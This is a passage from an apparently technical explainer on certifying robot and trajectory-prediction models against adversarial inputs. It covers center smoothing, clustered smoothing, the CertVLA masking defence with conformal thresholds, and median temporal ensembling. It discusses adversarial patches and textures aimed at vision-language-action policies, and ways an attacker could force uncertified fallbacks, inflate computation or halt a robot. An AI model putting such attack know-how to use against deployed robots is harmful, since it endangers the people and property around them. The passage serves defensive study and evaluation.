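To certify the result at x, the engineer enlarges the ball around the returned chunk until it contains more than a fraction Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy outputs, which is 69% for ε/σ = 0.5. The radius of this enlarged ball is R.

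1. By the Gaussian bound, this larger ball still contains more than half of the noisy outputs after any disturbance of length up to ε.
2. At the disturbed image x′, the smoothed policy returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs there. The radius of this smallest ball can't exceed R, because by step 1 the ball of radius R also contains at least half.
3. The two balls together contain more than 100% of the noisy outputs at x′, so they must share at least one chunk y.
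4. The distance from the old centre to y is at most R, and so is the distance from y to the new centre. By the triangle inequality,

$$d\big(\bar\pi(x),\bar\pi(x')\big)\le 2R .$$

The bound holds for the chunk that the smoothed policy returns, including all 112 numbers.

#### The version with samples

Finding the smallest ball exactly is computationally hard for a general distance, so the practical version considers only the sampled chunks as centres. It computes each chunk's median distance to the others and returns the chunk with the smallest median. Any two chunks in the best ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so a ball of radius 2r around any one of them covers the rest. The chosen chunk's ball therefore has at most twice the smallest possible radius. In step 4, the second distance can be 2R instead of R, so the final bound is 3R.

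Restricting the centre to sampled chunks loosens the bound but probably makes the method safer. In the obstacle example, the smallest ball containing half of the outputs covers the two left-hand plans. Its exact centre is halfway between them, at −0.25 in both steps. That plan may clip the obstacle, and the policy did not produce it for any noisy copy of the image. The sampled version returns one of the two left-hand plans, because it always chooses a chunk that the policy produced, although from a noisy image.

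The sampled method uses three batches: the first to find the centre, the second to check that the ball around it contains close to half of the outputs, and the third to measure the distances from which R is calculated. If the check fails, the method abstains. At 99% confidence with 1,000 copies in each batch, the share that the ball must contain rises from 69% to about 83%. With 100 copies in each batch, the allowances for sampling error raise the required share to about 100%, so the method usually gives no certificate.

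#### How tight is it?

Center smoothing worked well for a face detector in Kumar and Goldstein's tests. For disturbances up to twice the noise level, the median guaranteed overlap between the detector's box and its original position was at least 80% over 50 test images. Their other experiments mostly used 10,000 copies to find the center and up to a million for the certificate, and each example took one to three minutes.

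The factors of two and three can make the bound on an action chunk much too loose. For policy A, the largest change in any of the 16 heights is really at most 0.025, but the exact version gives a bound of 0.10 and the sampled version about 0.20. Separate medians with 1,000 copies gave a bound of 0.035.

The bound also doesn't shrink to zero as the disturbance does. Even at ε = 0, R is the radius of the ball that contains half of the outputs, so the bound is at least 2R. If all 112 numbers scatter independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, half of the chunks lie more than 0.53 from the centre in l2 distance. The bound is then above 1, even if no disturbance can move the chunk by more than 0.025. Center smoothing should therefore suit policies whose outputs barely scatter, or scatter in only a few directions. Kumar and Goldstein found tighter certificates when they reduced the noise for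 a given disturbance, which fits this explanation.

But less noise raises the ratio ε/σ, which raises the share of outputs that the ball must contain. At a ratio of 2, that share is 97.7%. If the policy has two plans and the more common one accounts for less than the required share, the ball has to extend to the other plan, and the bound is at least twice the distance between them. An attacker may be able to switch the plan, so the large bound isn't just a weakness of the proof.

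### Which distance?

The meaning of a center-smoothing certificate depends on the distance used. The table compares four distances on three errors of the same average size in the 16 heights.

| Distance between two chunks | Shift of 0.025 in every step | Alternating +0.025 and −0.025 | Error of 0.4 in one middle step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.4 |
| Average deviation | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
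| Difference in net movement | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sum of differences between successive steps | 0 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

The average is the same for all three errors, although the first makes the hand drift, the second makes it shake and the third makes it jerk suddenly. The largest deviation detects only the jerk. The last distance compares how each chunk changes from step to step, so it detects shaking but not a constant drift.

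Kumar and Goldstein allow distances with such blind spots because their proof needs only symmetry and the triangle inequality. One of their examples is the total variation distance between images, which is the last distance in the table applied to pixels.

An engineer can combine several distances by dividing each by its tolerance and taking the largest result:

$$d(a,b)=\max_j \frac{d_j(a,b)}{\tau_j}.$$

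This still satisfies the triangle inequality. If the certificate shows that d is at most 1, the executed chunk stays within every tolerance at once, including the one for net movement, which solves the problem with the median of sums. A further term can exceed 1 whenever two chunks disagree about opening or closing the gripper.

The conditions are strict, however. For 3R to be at most 1, about 83% of the noisy chunks must differ from the returned chunk by no more than a third of each tolerance. For example, if the hand may drift by at most 20 millimetres, those chunks must place it within about 7 millimetres of where the returned chunk does.

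### Keeping every plan

*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the plans as possible outputs. The method sorts the noisy outputs into clusters, takes a trimmed mean of each, and picks one of these means at random, with a probability equal to its cluster's share of the outputs. In the obstacle example, the arm would pass on the right in 40% of queries.

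The certificate puts a box inside each cluster and gives a lower bound on the probability that the disturbed output falls into one of the boxes. The proof applies the Gaussian bound to the share of outputs in each cluster and in each box. The guarantee weakens as the number of clusters grows.

The method was tested on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly through one of two gaps between obstacles. In one simulation with 100 flights, the original policy crashed 36 times, α-smoothing 41 times and the clustered version 10 times. The clustered version therefore crashed 76% less often than α-smoothing, which is a smaller reduction than the 90% in the abstract. These crash counts are empirical. The certificate covers the controller's output at one time step, so it doesn't bound an action chunk or a whole flight.

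Figueiredo and colleagues note that the proof requires the same division into clusters at the undisturbed image and at every disturbed one. Their algorithm finds the clusters from noisy copies of the undisturbed image. A robot under attack that receives only the disturbed image might find different clusters, and then the certificate wouldn't apply, so the engineer would have to fix the clusters in advance. A random choice at every query could also make the arm switch back and forth between two routes, which action chunks were partly meant to prevent.

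### Tests on predicted trajectories

The closest tests on long, correlated outputs come from self-driving research, where networks predict the future path of a pedestrian or car. Such a path has much the same form as an action chunk.

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) used a separate median for each coordinate. Each of the three predictors read a pedestrian's last nine positions and output the next twelve, or 24 numbers. The disturbance could have a total l2 length of up to 0.1 metres, about three centimetres per position if spread evenly. A filter removed part of the added noise before each prediction. The final error in the table is the distance between the last predicted position and the true one.

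| Predictor | Final error: original | Smoothed | Certified worst case | Collisions: original | Smoothed | Certified worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.4% | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 8.8% | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.1% | 10.6% | 57% |

Only the worst-case columns come from certificates. The certified collision rate counts every case where another person is inside the certified limits, so it doesn't mean an attack could cause collisions in half of the cases. Ignoring correlations between steps does no harm here, because a collision happens at a single time step.

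Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly, and processing 100 noisy copies took less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card. For EqMotion, the noise filter reduced the certified half-width at the final position from 1.20 to 0.78 metres at the same accuracy. The mean gave much wider limits than the median.

The certified figures are somewhat optimistic, though. The published code takes the percentiles from 100 samples without allowing for sampling error. With σ = 0.2 metres, for example, it would use the 69th percentile, but it would need the 88th smallest sample for all 48 limits to hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence. For normally distributed outputs, using that sample would more than double the width.

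Bahari and colleagues also tested a version of EqMotion that makes 20 predictions and keeps the one closest to the true future. The final error fell from 1.13 to 0.39 metres and the certified half-width from 0.99 to 0.51. But a car or a robot can't choose a prediction this way, because it doesn't know the true future when it has to act.

*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies a whole path with one yes-or-no test of whether its average distance from the true path is below a threshold, so it doesn't need a box. Like the sampled version of center smoothing, it returns one of the predicted paths, because an average of them could be physically implausible. For one pedestrian and noise of 0.3 metres, the predictor Trajectron++ had a certified radius of 0.73 metres at a threshold of 2 metres. For the same pedestrian and noise, AgentFormer had no certificate at 2 metres and a radius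 of 0.25 metres at 3 metres. These radii cover all of a predictor's possible outputs, and each took a million predictions to compute.

However, the theorem guarantees only that at least half of the noisy inputs still lead to acceptable predictions after a disturbance. It doesn't guarantee that the path returned for the disturbed input is acceptable. The threshold also refers to the true path, so an engineer can compute these certificates only for recorded data.

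In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of smoothing for cars without computing any certificate. They averaged the predictions from 20 noisy copies of a car's past path. They added the noise either to the positions or to the underlying controls, such as acceleration. Adding it to the controls keeps the noisy paths physically plausible. The attack changed the car's past path by up to 1 metre. The scenes were left turns in a driving simulator and entries to German roundabouts. All figures in the table are average errors, for noise of 0.25 metres or its rough equivalent in the controls.

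| Predictor and scene | Smoothing | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, roundabout | none | 0.12 m | 6.34 m |
| | positions | 0.34 m | 2.71 m |
| | controls, also during training | 0.38 m | 1.10 m |
| Trajectron++, left turn | none | 0.47 m | 2.06 m |
| | positions | 0.47 m | 2.02 m |
| ADAPT, left turn | none | 1.17 m | 2.95 m |
| | controls | 1.16 m | 1.43 m |

The benefit ranges from large to almost none. In one roundabout test with smaller attacks, strong noise in the controls even raised Trajectron++'s error from 5.0 metres without smoothing to 10.6 metres. Schumann and colleagues left open whether certificates for such predictions would be tight enough to be useful.

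Figueiredo and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later computed certificates for the left-turn scenes, with 40 output numbers per prediction. They also measured how averaging affects decisions by having a simulated car go whenever the prediction gave at least a 95% probability that the other car would wait. In 200 recorded scenes, both cars went in 16.5% of cases with α-smoothing, 7.5% with the plain average and 2.5% with clusters. Averaging had hidden the possibility that the other driver would go. These percentages are again empirical.

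None of these studies certifies the action chunks of a robot policy, and no smoothing certificate that does so seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Seferis and colleagues mention robot commands from VLAs as a possible application, but their certificate covers a class of outputs. The trajectory predictors also have a much easier task than a VLA, and the pedestrian models of Bahari and colleagues take only 18 numbers as input. If a camera image is given enough noise to cover a disturbance of useful size, a VLA's chunks may vary too widely for any of these bounds to help.

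## How can masking certify action chunks against a visual patch?

A printed patch usually lies far outside the small l2 balls that smoothing certificates cover, but it changes only part of the image. If a grey mask covers the whole patch, the policy's output no longer depends on what was printed there. Because the patch could be anywhere, or absent, CertVLA, the defence by Lu and colleagues, masks the image in many places and compares the resulting action chunks. It adapts a method for image labels.

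### Two masks for a label

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses a grid of square masks spaced closely enough that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. Masks M pixels wide, placed s pixels apart, do this for any patch up to M − s + 1 pixels wide. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch of up to 38 by 38, eight positions along each side need masks 61 pixels wide, placed 24 pixels apart. Each of these 64 masks hides 7.4% of the image. Four positions per side would need only 16 masks, but each would be 84 pixels wide and hide 14%.

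Suppose a photograph shows a cup, and a patch changes the classifier's output to "dog". Hiding the patch should restore the label "cup". But most of the masks leave the patch visible, so a majority vote would return "dog". PatchCleanser settles the disagreement with a second round of masks:

1. Classify the image under each mask separately. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each masked image whose label differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If the label stays the same under all of them, return it.
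3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

The result is provably correct if, on the clean image, the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. In step 1, one of the masks hides the patch and restores the right label, so a unanimous label must be right. In step 2, one of the second masks hides the patch, so a label that stays the same under all of them must be right. The majority label in step 3 must also be right. If it were wrong, the image whose mask hides the patch would have a minority label. That label would pass the test in step 2, and the algorithm would already have returned it.

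With 64 masks, checking this condition takes 2,080 different masked images. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the pixels, 62.1% of the test images met the condition, while the defended classifier labelled 83.9% correctly without an attack. Its accuracy on this test set is therefore at least 62.1% against any attacker who respects the size limit, including one who knows the defence. The check uses clean images with known labels, so it doesn't require running an attack.

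In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the computation of the second round. They arrange the masks so that any possible patch is hidden by k of them, and then vote once on the label. If the labels disagree and one label occurs exactly k times, that label wins. Otherwise the majority label wins. They report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

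Their four theorems cover only how many masks it takes to hide every patch k times, however, and the voting rule doesn't look safe. If k = 6 of 24 masks hide the patch and give the right label, the patch could still produce the same wrong label in 17 of the other 18 images and leave the last one right. The right label then occurs seven times instead of six, and the rule returns the majority label, which is wrong. Unless a further argument excludes this case, 75.5% isn't a guarantee in the same sense as 62.1%.

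One round of masks could also protect an action. If more than half of the masks hid the patch, the median of each coordinate would lie within the range of the patch-free predictions. But to hide the patch that often, each mask would have to cover more than half of the image.

### Comparing action chunks

CertVLA keeps the second round of masks but allows outputs to differ within a tolerance, since even harmless masks change an action slightly. For each mask i, the policy computes an action chunk A_i, which Lu and colleagues call an anchor, from the image with that mask alone. The policy then computes A_{i,j} from the image with masks i and j together. An anchor is acceptable if no second mask changes it by more than usual.

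The distance between the two chunks is

$$d(A_{i,j},A_i)=\frac{1}{hD}\sum_{r=1}^{h}\sum_{u=1}^{D}\frac{|A_{i,j}[r,u]-A_i[r,u]|}{\eta_u(A_i[r,u])},$$

where r runs over the h executed steps and u over the D coordinates. The denominator η_u is the distance from the anchor's value to the farther end of that coordinate's range. If the anchor has a hand height of 0.6 on the scale from −1 to +1, the farther end is 1.6 away, so a change of 0.16 counts as 0.1. Swapping the two chunks can change the result, because the scaling depends on the anchor.

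What counts as a usual change depends on the masks. A second mask over an empty corner of the table hardly affects the action, but one over the cup may affect it a lot. Lu and colleagues therefore record the distances for every pair of masks in clean rollouts and take the 95th percentile as the pair's scale, Q_{i,j}. The normalised disagreement is

$$z_{i,j}=\frac{d(A_{i,j},A_i)}{Q_{i,j}+\epsilon},$$

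with a tiny ε of 10⁻⁸ to avoid division by zero. A value of 1 means that the second mask changed the anchor about as much as it does in the most sensitive 5% of clean queries.

Here is an invented example with only three masks:

| Anchor | Second mask 1 | Second mask 2 | Second mask 3 | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Mask 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Mask 3 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.9 |

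The anchor from mask 2 is the most stable, so this query has a score of 1.1. The score of a whole rollout e is the worst score among its queries q:

$$S_e=\max_q\;\min_i\;\max_j\;z_{e,q,i,j}.$$

If the rollout's next query scores 1.6 and all others score less, the rollout scores 1.6. That score is the lowest threshold at which every query has at least one anchor that stays within the threshold under every second mask.

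### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

The threshold τ comes from conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses the scores of past cases to set a threshold with a known rate of false alarms. Suppose nine clean rollouts have the scores 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.9 and 3.0, and a tenth clean rollout will run under the same conditions. If the ten rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It therefore has a 50% chance of being no higher than the fifth smallest old score, 1.2, and a 90% chance of being no higher than the largest, 3.0.

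In general, let α be the acceptable share of false alarms and n the number of calibration rollouts. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, with

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

A new clean rollout then passes with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution of the scores. At α = 0.05, the method needs at least 19 rollouts. With nine, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so there is no valid threshold. Lu and colleagues use separate rollouts for the scales and the threshold. If they used the same rollouts for both, the scales would be fitted to those rollouts, and a new rollout's score would no longer be comparable with theirs.

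*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. A single set may by chance give a threshold that passes noticeably more or fewer clean rollouts, but this variation shrinks as the set grows.

α controls only false alarms on clean rollouts. The proof about attacks holds for any τ, even one an engineer picks by hand. But a smaller α means a larger τ, so more rollouts pass and each certificate permits larger deviations.

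### What the robot does at each query

At run time the robot has only the image it receives, which may contain a patch. It goes through the masks in a fixed order:

1. Compute the anchor A_i for mask i.
2. Add each second mask in turn and compute the normalised disagreement. As soon as one exceeds τ, abandon this anchor and move to the next mask.
3. If an anchor stays within τ under every second mask, execute it and mark the query as certified.
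4. If no anchor passes, execute the anchor with the lowest disagreement seen so far, and mark the query as uncertified.

The executed action comes from an image with only one mask, which hides less of the scene than the two masks used in the checks. The fallback in step 4 has no guarantee. Its choice of anchor is also fairly rough, because an anchor's recorded disagreement stops growing once the algorithm abandons it. An anchor that narrowly fails its first check can rank above one that passes 63 checks and fails the last by slightly more, even if the first anchor would have done far worse in later checks.

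#### The number of policy calls

With K masks, the algorithm may need one call for the unmasked image, K for the anchors and K² for the pairs. For K = 64, that is 4,161 calls for one action chunk. Even if the first anchor passes, the algorithm makes 66 calls. The speeds of OpenVLA-OFT imply roughly a tenth of a second per call. At that rate, 66 calls in sequence would take nearly seven seconds and 4,161 would take about seven minutes, while the arm in the running example has 0.16 seconds.

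An attacker can influence how much computation is needed. In the grid of 64 masks, only the last mask fully hides a patch in the bottom right corner. If the patch dominates the policy's output whenever it is visible, each of the other 63 anchors may not be eliminated until its final check, which brings the total computation close to the maximum.

If all masks use the same grey, the order of two masks doesn't affect the image, and using the same mask twice has the same effect as using it once. Only 2,081 of the 4,161 images are therefore different. The model can process these in parallel, although thousands of images per query is a lot for a model with billions of parameters. Using 16 masks would reduce the maximum to 273 calls before removing duplicates, but the masks would hide more of the scene.

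### What a certified query proves

The proof that a patch can't control a certified action is short:

1. Some mask j* in the grid hides the entire patch.
2. Under masks i and j* together, the attacked image and the clean image are identical, because the mask overwrites every pixel that differed.
3. The policy therefore outputs the same chunk A_{i,j*} for both images.
4. The executed anchor passed its check against every second mask, including j*. Its distance from this patch-free chunk is therefore at most τ(Q_{i,j*} + ε).

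The argument holds even if nobody knows which mask is j*. It also doesn't depend on how the attacker made the patch, what the patch looks like or how much the attacker knows about the defence.

Step 3 requires the policy to be a fixed function of its input. Two of the four VLAs that Lu and colleagues test, π0 and π0.5, use flow matching to generate each chunk from random noise. If every call uses fresh noise, the proof still shows that the executed chunk is close to one possible output for a patch-free image, but the next output may follow a different route. Using the same noise for all masked images within a query would fix this.

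The policies see one image from a fixed camera and one from a wrist camera, and a patch usually appears at different places in the two. The main text doesn't explain how one mask index covers both images. Combining every mask position in one image with every position in the other would turn 64 masks into 4,096 and raise the number of ordered mask pairs to almost 17 million.

#### The wrong reference?

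The executed anchor is close to the action the policy would output for a clean image with two parts hidden. An operator would probably rather know how far the anchor is from the action for the clean, unmasked image, but the proof doesn't bound that distance.

The difference matters when a mask hides the object the robot needs. If mask i covers the cup, the policy may hold the hand still, and no second mask changes this, because the cup is already out of sight. The anchor is perfectly consistent and passes, although it does nothing to advance the task. The algorithm executes the first anchor that passes, without searching for one that leaves the cup visible. PatchCleanser avoids this by checking every masked image against the true label.

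For labels, it is possible to prove more about an image that already contains a patch, but this requires many more masked images. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier masking certificates can never apply to an image whose label a patch has changed. Those certificates require every masked label to match the label of the unmasked image, but at least one mask hides the patch and restores the right label. MRCert proves that the recovered label is the clean one, but it applies up to four masks at once. With a grid of 64 masks, that would produce about 679,000 different masked images. On ImageNet, MRCert reached 35.1% certified accuracy on images with patches 16 pixels wide. CertVLA can certify attacked images with only two masks because its guarantee about the result is weaker.

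#### Large errors inside a small average

Because the distance is an average, it can hide a large change in a single number, as in the earlier gripper example. OpenVLA-OFT executes 56 numbers per query in simulation, so moving one of them across its full range adds only 1/56, or about 0.018, to the distance, which is within a tolerance of 0.02.

The tolerance also differs between pairs of masks. With τ = 1.5, a pair with Q = 0.01 has a tolerance of 0.015. A pair that hides something important might have Q = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.15, which would allow all eight gripper commands to flip from closed to open, a change with a distance of 8/56, or 0.143. Scaling by the usual disagreement prevents many false alarms, but it makes the certificate weakest for the masks that disturb the policy most. An engineer could add a separate limit for the gripper without changing the proof, since step 4 works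 for any quantity the algorithm checks under every second mask.

### From single queries to task success

A rollout counts as certified if every one of its queries is certified. Lu and colleagues prove in their second theorem, which follows directly from the first, that each chunk executed in a certified rollout is within the tolerance of a patch-free prediction made at the same moment. The patch can move between queries as long as its image stays within the size limit in each defended view.

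The theorem compares actions only at the same moment, from the state the robot has actually reached under attack. That may not be the state it would have reached without the attack. Small permitted deviations could still add up to a failed task.

To link consistent actions to task success, Lu and colleagues add an assumption called dual-mask rollout correctness. It holds for a task, a policy and an environment if a defended rollout completes the task whenever all its action chunks stay within tolerance of a patch-free two-mask prediction. Under this assumption, every certified rollout succeeds, whatever the patch.

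This last result adds very little to the assumption. The theorem shows that the chunks in a certified rollout are consistent, and the assumption is that rollouts with consistent chunks succeed. This assumption, dual-mask rollout correctness, is hard to verify because it covers every sequence of permitted actions and every state these can lead to, so no finite number of successful test runs can prove it. Xiang and colleagues' condition for labels looks similar, but an engineer can check it on a given image with 2,080 calls.

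A single certified rollout that fails would disprove it, though. The results below don't show how often this happened, because they count a rollout as certified only if it also succeeded.

### Tests in simulation

Lu and colleagues tested the defence on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten manipulation tasks each. The Spatial suite varies where objects are, Object varies the objects, Goal varies the task and Long has multi-stage tasks. The attacks used printed patches and textures on objects to disturb the policy. In the table, the first number is the percentage of rollouts that succeeded with the defence, and the second is the percentage that both succeeded and were certified.

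| Attack | Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | OpenVLA (fine-tuned) | 96 / 96 | 96 / 64 | 96 / 94 | 88 / 76 | 94.0 / 82.5 |
| Patch | OpenVLA-OFT | 98 / 98 | 94 / 94 | 98 / 98 | 86 / 86 | 94.0 / 94.0 |
| Patch | π0 | 82 / 36 | 92 / 84 | 86 / 61 | 74 / 66 | 83.5 / 61.8 |
| Patch | π0.5 | 96 / 72 | 97 / 89 | 84 / 68 | 86 / 77 | 90.8 / 76.5 |
| Texture | OpenVLA (fine-tuned) | 84 / 82 | 77 / 30 | 83 / 83 | 37 / 30 | 70.3 / 56.3 |
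| Texture | OpenVLA-OFT | 88 / 88 | 94 / 92 | 90 / 90 | 40 / 37 | 78.0 / 76.8 |
| Texture | π0 | 88 / 38 | 92 / 80 | 82 / 62 | 74 / 70 | 84.0 / 62.5 |
| Texture | π0.5 | 100 / 92 | 94 / 88 | 94 / 88 | 90 / 86 | 94.5 / 88.5 |

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on images with two masks so that it would cope better with hidden areas. As *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) notes about its own classifiers, *PatchCleanser*'s guarantee for labels still holds after such fine-tuning, because retraining changes neither the masks nor the checks. The table shows no such fine-tuning for the other three policies.

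The gap between the two numbers is largest for π0 on the Spatial suite, where 82% of the rollouts succeeded under patches, but more than half of these successes had at least one query that failed the check. A single failed query voids the certificate for the whole rollout. Lu and colleagues see the larger gaps of π0 and π0.5 as evidence that success and certification should be reported separately. Random noise in the two policies' outputs may also contribute to these gaps if each masked image gets its own noise.

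Textures were much harder than patches for both OpenVLA models on the Long suite, where success fell to 37% and 40%. The main text gives no detailed reason for this. A mask that hides a texture also hides much of the object, which the robot may need to see at several stages of the task. A texture also grows in the wrist camera's image as the hand approaches, so it could exceed the certified size just when the robot is about to grasp, and the proof would no longer apply.

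The table has no success rates without the defence, so it doesn't show how much CertVLA helps in simulation or how much the masks lower success when there is no attack. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough baseline. An ordinary OpenVLA failed in every rollout on the same four suites when attacked with a patch designed to maximise its action errors. The paper's defence, which uses the policy's attention to find suspicious regions and edit them, raised success to 52.9% and took 0.55 seconds per step on average, but it has no certificate. CertVLA's 94% for OpenVLA can't be fairly compared with these results, because that model had extra training with masks and the exact attacks may differ.

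Further tests varied the size and number of the masks. With the certified patch size fixed at 38 pixels, a denser grid of smaller masks raised both the success rate and the certified rate. Certifying larger patches lowered both. When the masks hid more of the image, OpenVLA-OFT's performance dropped more than π0's.

### Certified rates depend on the attacker

Unlike the 62.1% for PatchCleanser, the 94% for OpenVLA-OFT is not a guarantee against every possible patch. Xiang and colleagues computed the 62.1% from clean images, using a condition that rules out every successful attack on those images. Lu and colleagues got the 94% by running particular attacks and counting how many rollouts passed.

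A different attacker might try to make the check fail instead of causing the largest action error. When the check fails, the robot executes an uncertified fallback, which the certificate does not cover. The theorem still holds because it applies only to queries that pass. But it does not prevent a patch from lowering the certified rate to zero, so the measured rates are not a lower bound over all patches within the size limit.

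If the robot stopped whenever a query failed the check, only certified actions would reach the motors. But an attacker could then halt the robot by making queries fail, just as an attacker can make a label vote abstain. Xiang and colleagues raise the same objection to label defences that only detect a patch and refuse to answer.

### Why do so many rollouts pass?

All the main results use α = 0.5. If the scores have no ties, a new clean rollout should then have about a 50% chance of passing. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* derives the expected pass rate for any number n of calibration rollouts as k/(n + 1), which is 50% when n is odd and slightly more when n is even.

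Yet at least 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's rollouts under patch attacks passed, since 94% both succeeded and passed. All eight averages in the table are above 50%. The theory is about clean rollouts and these were under attack, but a patch seems unlikely to make the masked predictions agree more often.

Several explanations are possible, and some are easy to rule out:

- **Ties.** If many calibration rollouts had exactly the same score as the threshold, more than half of new rollouts could pass. But OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous numbers, so exact ties should be rare.
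- **A small calibration set.** For one fixed set, the pass rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows for scores without ties. With only three calibration rollouts, the chance of a pass rate of 94% or more is about 1%. With nine, it is below one in 10,000.
- **One threshold for all suites.** If easy and hard suites shared a threshold, the easy ones could pass far more than half of the time. But the hard ones would then pass less often, and the average would stay near 50% if the calibration set had the same mix.
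- **Different conditions.** The calibration rollouts may have differed systematically from the test rollouts, for example because the unmasked policy controlled the robot. They would then not be exchangeable, and the prediction of 50% would not apply.

Different conditions seem the most likely of these explanations, but the main text neither discusses the discrepancy nor gives the number of calibration rollouts. The explanation matters for the tolerance τ, though not for the proof that masks erase the patch. If the calibration scores were unusually high, τ is larger than α = 0.5 suggests, so the certificates allow larger deviations than a reader would expect.

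### The trial on a real robot

Lu and colleagues also tested the defence on a physical pick-and-place arm controlled by π0.5, with ten runs in each condition. The arm succeeded in nine runs without a patch and in four with a printed patch. With the defence, it succeeded in six runs despite the patch, and three of those were certified.

The defence therefore recovered 40% of the lost success, but with so few runs, this could easily be chance. If the defence had no effect and the ten successes fell randomly among the 20 attacked runs, the defended runs would still do at least this well about a third of the time. The three certified runs show that a real rollout can pass the check at every query. In the other three successful runs, at least one query failed the check.

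## What do overlapping action chunks guarantee when some are corrupted?

Masking needs extra policy calls for every action. Many robots already query the policy again before they finish the previous chunk, so the chunks overlap and provide several predictions of the same action without extra calls.

Temporal ensembling averages these entries and sends the result to the motors. ACT, a policy for two-armed robots, introduced it in 2023 to avoid jerks when one chunk replaces another. *NestDex* (2026), a system for robot hands, still uses it and queries the policy at every time step. Averaging can also improve accuracy. On simulated tasks without disturbances, Lazzati and colleagues found that an equally weighted average of predictions made at different times was closer to the demonstrated action than the prediction of a policy that always uses an image of the same age.

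The usual average gives the predictions slightly different weights:

$$a=\frac{\sum_k e^{-mk}\,a_k}{\sum_k e^{-mk}} .$$

In ACT and *NestDex*, k = 0 is the oldest prediction, so the oldest counts most. Jiang numbers them in the reverse order in a September study of what happens when some predictions are corrupted. With eight predictions and the common setting m = 0.01, the smallest weight is 93% of the largest, so the order hardly matters and the result is close to a plain mean.

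### How many predictions cover a time step

In Jiang's main example, a chunk has 16 entries and the policy reads the two latest observations. The first entry is for the time step of the older observation, which has already passed, so 15 entries are usable. A query at time t covers steps t to t + 14.

If the robot queries the policy every two steps, at even times, step 100 gets eight predictions, from the queries at 86, 88, 90 and so on up to 100. Step 101 gets only seven, because the chunk from time 86 ends at step 100. In general, the number of predictions for a step is 15 divided by the number of steps between queries, rounded up or down. Querying at every step gives 15 predictions, every three steps gives five, and every four steps gives three or four.

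### One bad prediction against the mean and the median

Suppose there are seven predictions of the hand height. Five come from clean images and are 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.13. The other two come from corrupted images, and both are 5. The mean of all seven is 1.51, and it would be about 286,000 if the two bad values were each a million. Even a single bad value can move the mean by any amount.

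On a real arm, the controller would probably clip each prediction to the valid range from −1 to +1. The two bad values would then each become 1, and the mean would be 0.37. If the full range again represents ten centimetres, that is still about 13 millimetres from the mean of the clean values.

Jiang replaces the mean with the coordinate-wise median and calls the method median temporal ensembling. In the example, the median is the fourth smallest value, 0.12, however large the two bad values are. The change takes one line of code and needs no retraining.

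The median always stays within the range of the clean predictions if fewer than half of the predictions are corrupted. To prove this for one coordinate, let q of the M predictions be corrupted, with 2q < M, and sort all M values:

1. Among the q + 1 smallest values, at least one is clean, because only q are corrupted. The (q + 1)-th smallest value is therefore no lower than the lowest clean value.
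2. Among the q + 1 largest values, at least one is clean too. The (M − q)-th smallest value is therefore no higher than the highest clean value.
3. Since 2q < M, the middle of the sorted list lies between these two positions. This also holds if M is even and the median is the average of the two middle values.

The proof makes no assumption about the corrupted values, so it covers an attacker who knows the method and chooses those values jointly. Applying the proof to each coordinate shows that the whole action stays within a box around the clean predictions.

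#### Why half is the limit

Statisticians measure this kind of robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the inputs someone must corrupt to push the result arbitrarily far. For the mean of M values, it is 1/M, which approaches zero as M grows. For the median, it is 4/7 with seven values and 4/8 with eight.

A rule that always outputs zero never breaks down, so an upper limit makes sense only for rules whose output shifts with their inputs. The usual condition is translation equivariance, which means that adding the same number to every input adds that number to the result. Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, cites a 1982 result that no such rule for n values can have a breakdown point above ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, a limit the median reaches. *Breakdown and groups* derives such limits from a rule's symmetries.

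For example, if four of eight predictions are near 0.1 and the other four are near 1,000, either group could be the clean one. A rule that must stay near the clean group would have to give two different answers to the same list.

The median had already been used for this purpose in distributed learning, where many computers send estimates and some may be faulty. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses the coordinate-wise median and a trimmed mean for this setting. With action chunks, a single policy produces all the estimates, at different times.

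### A count instead of a size

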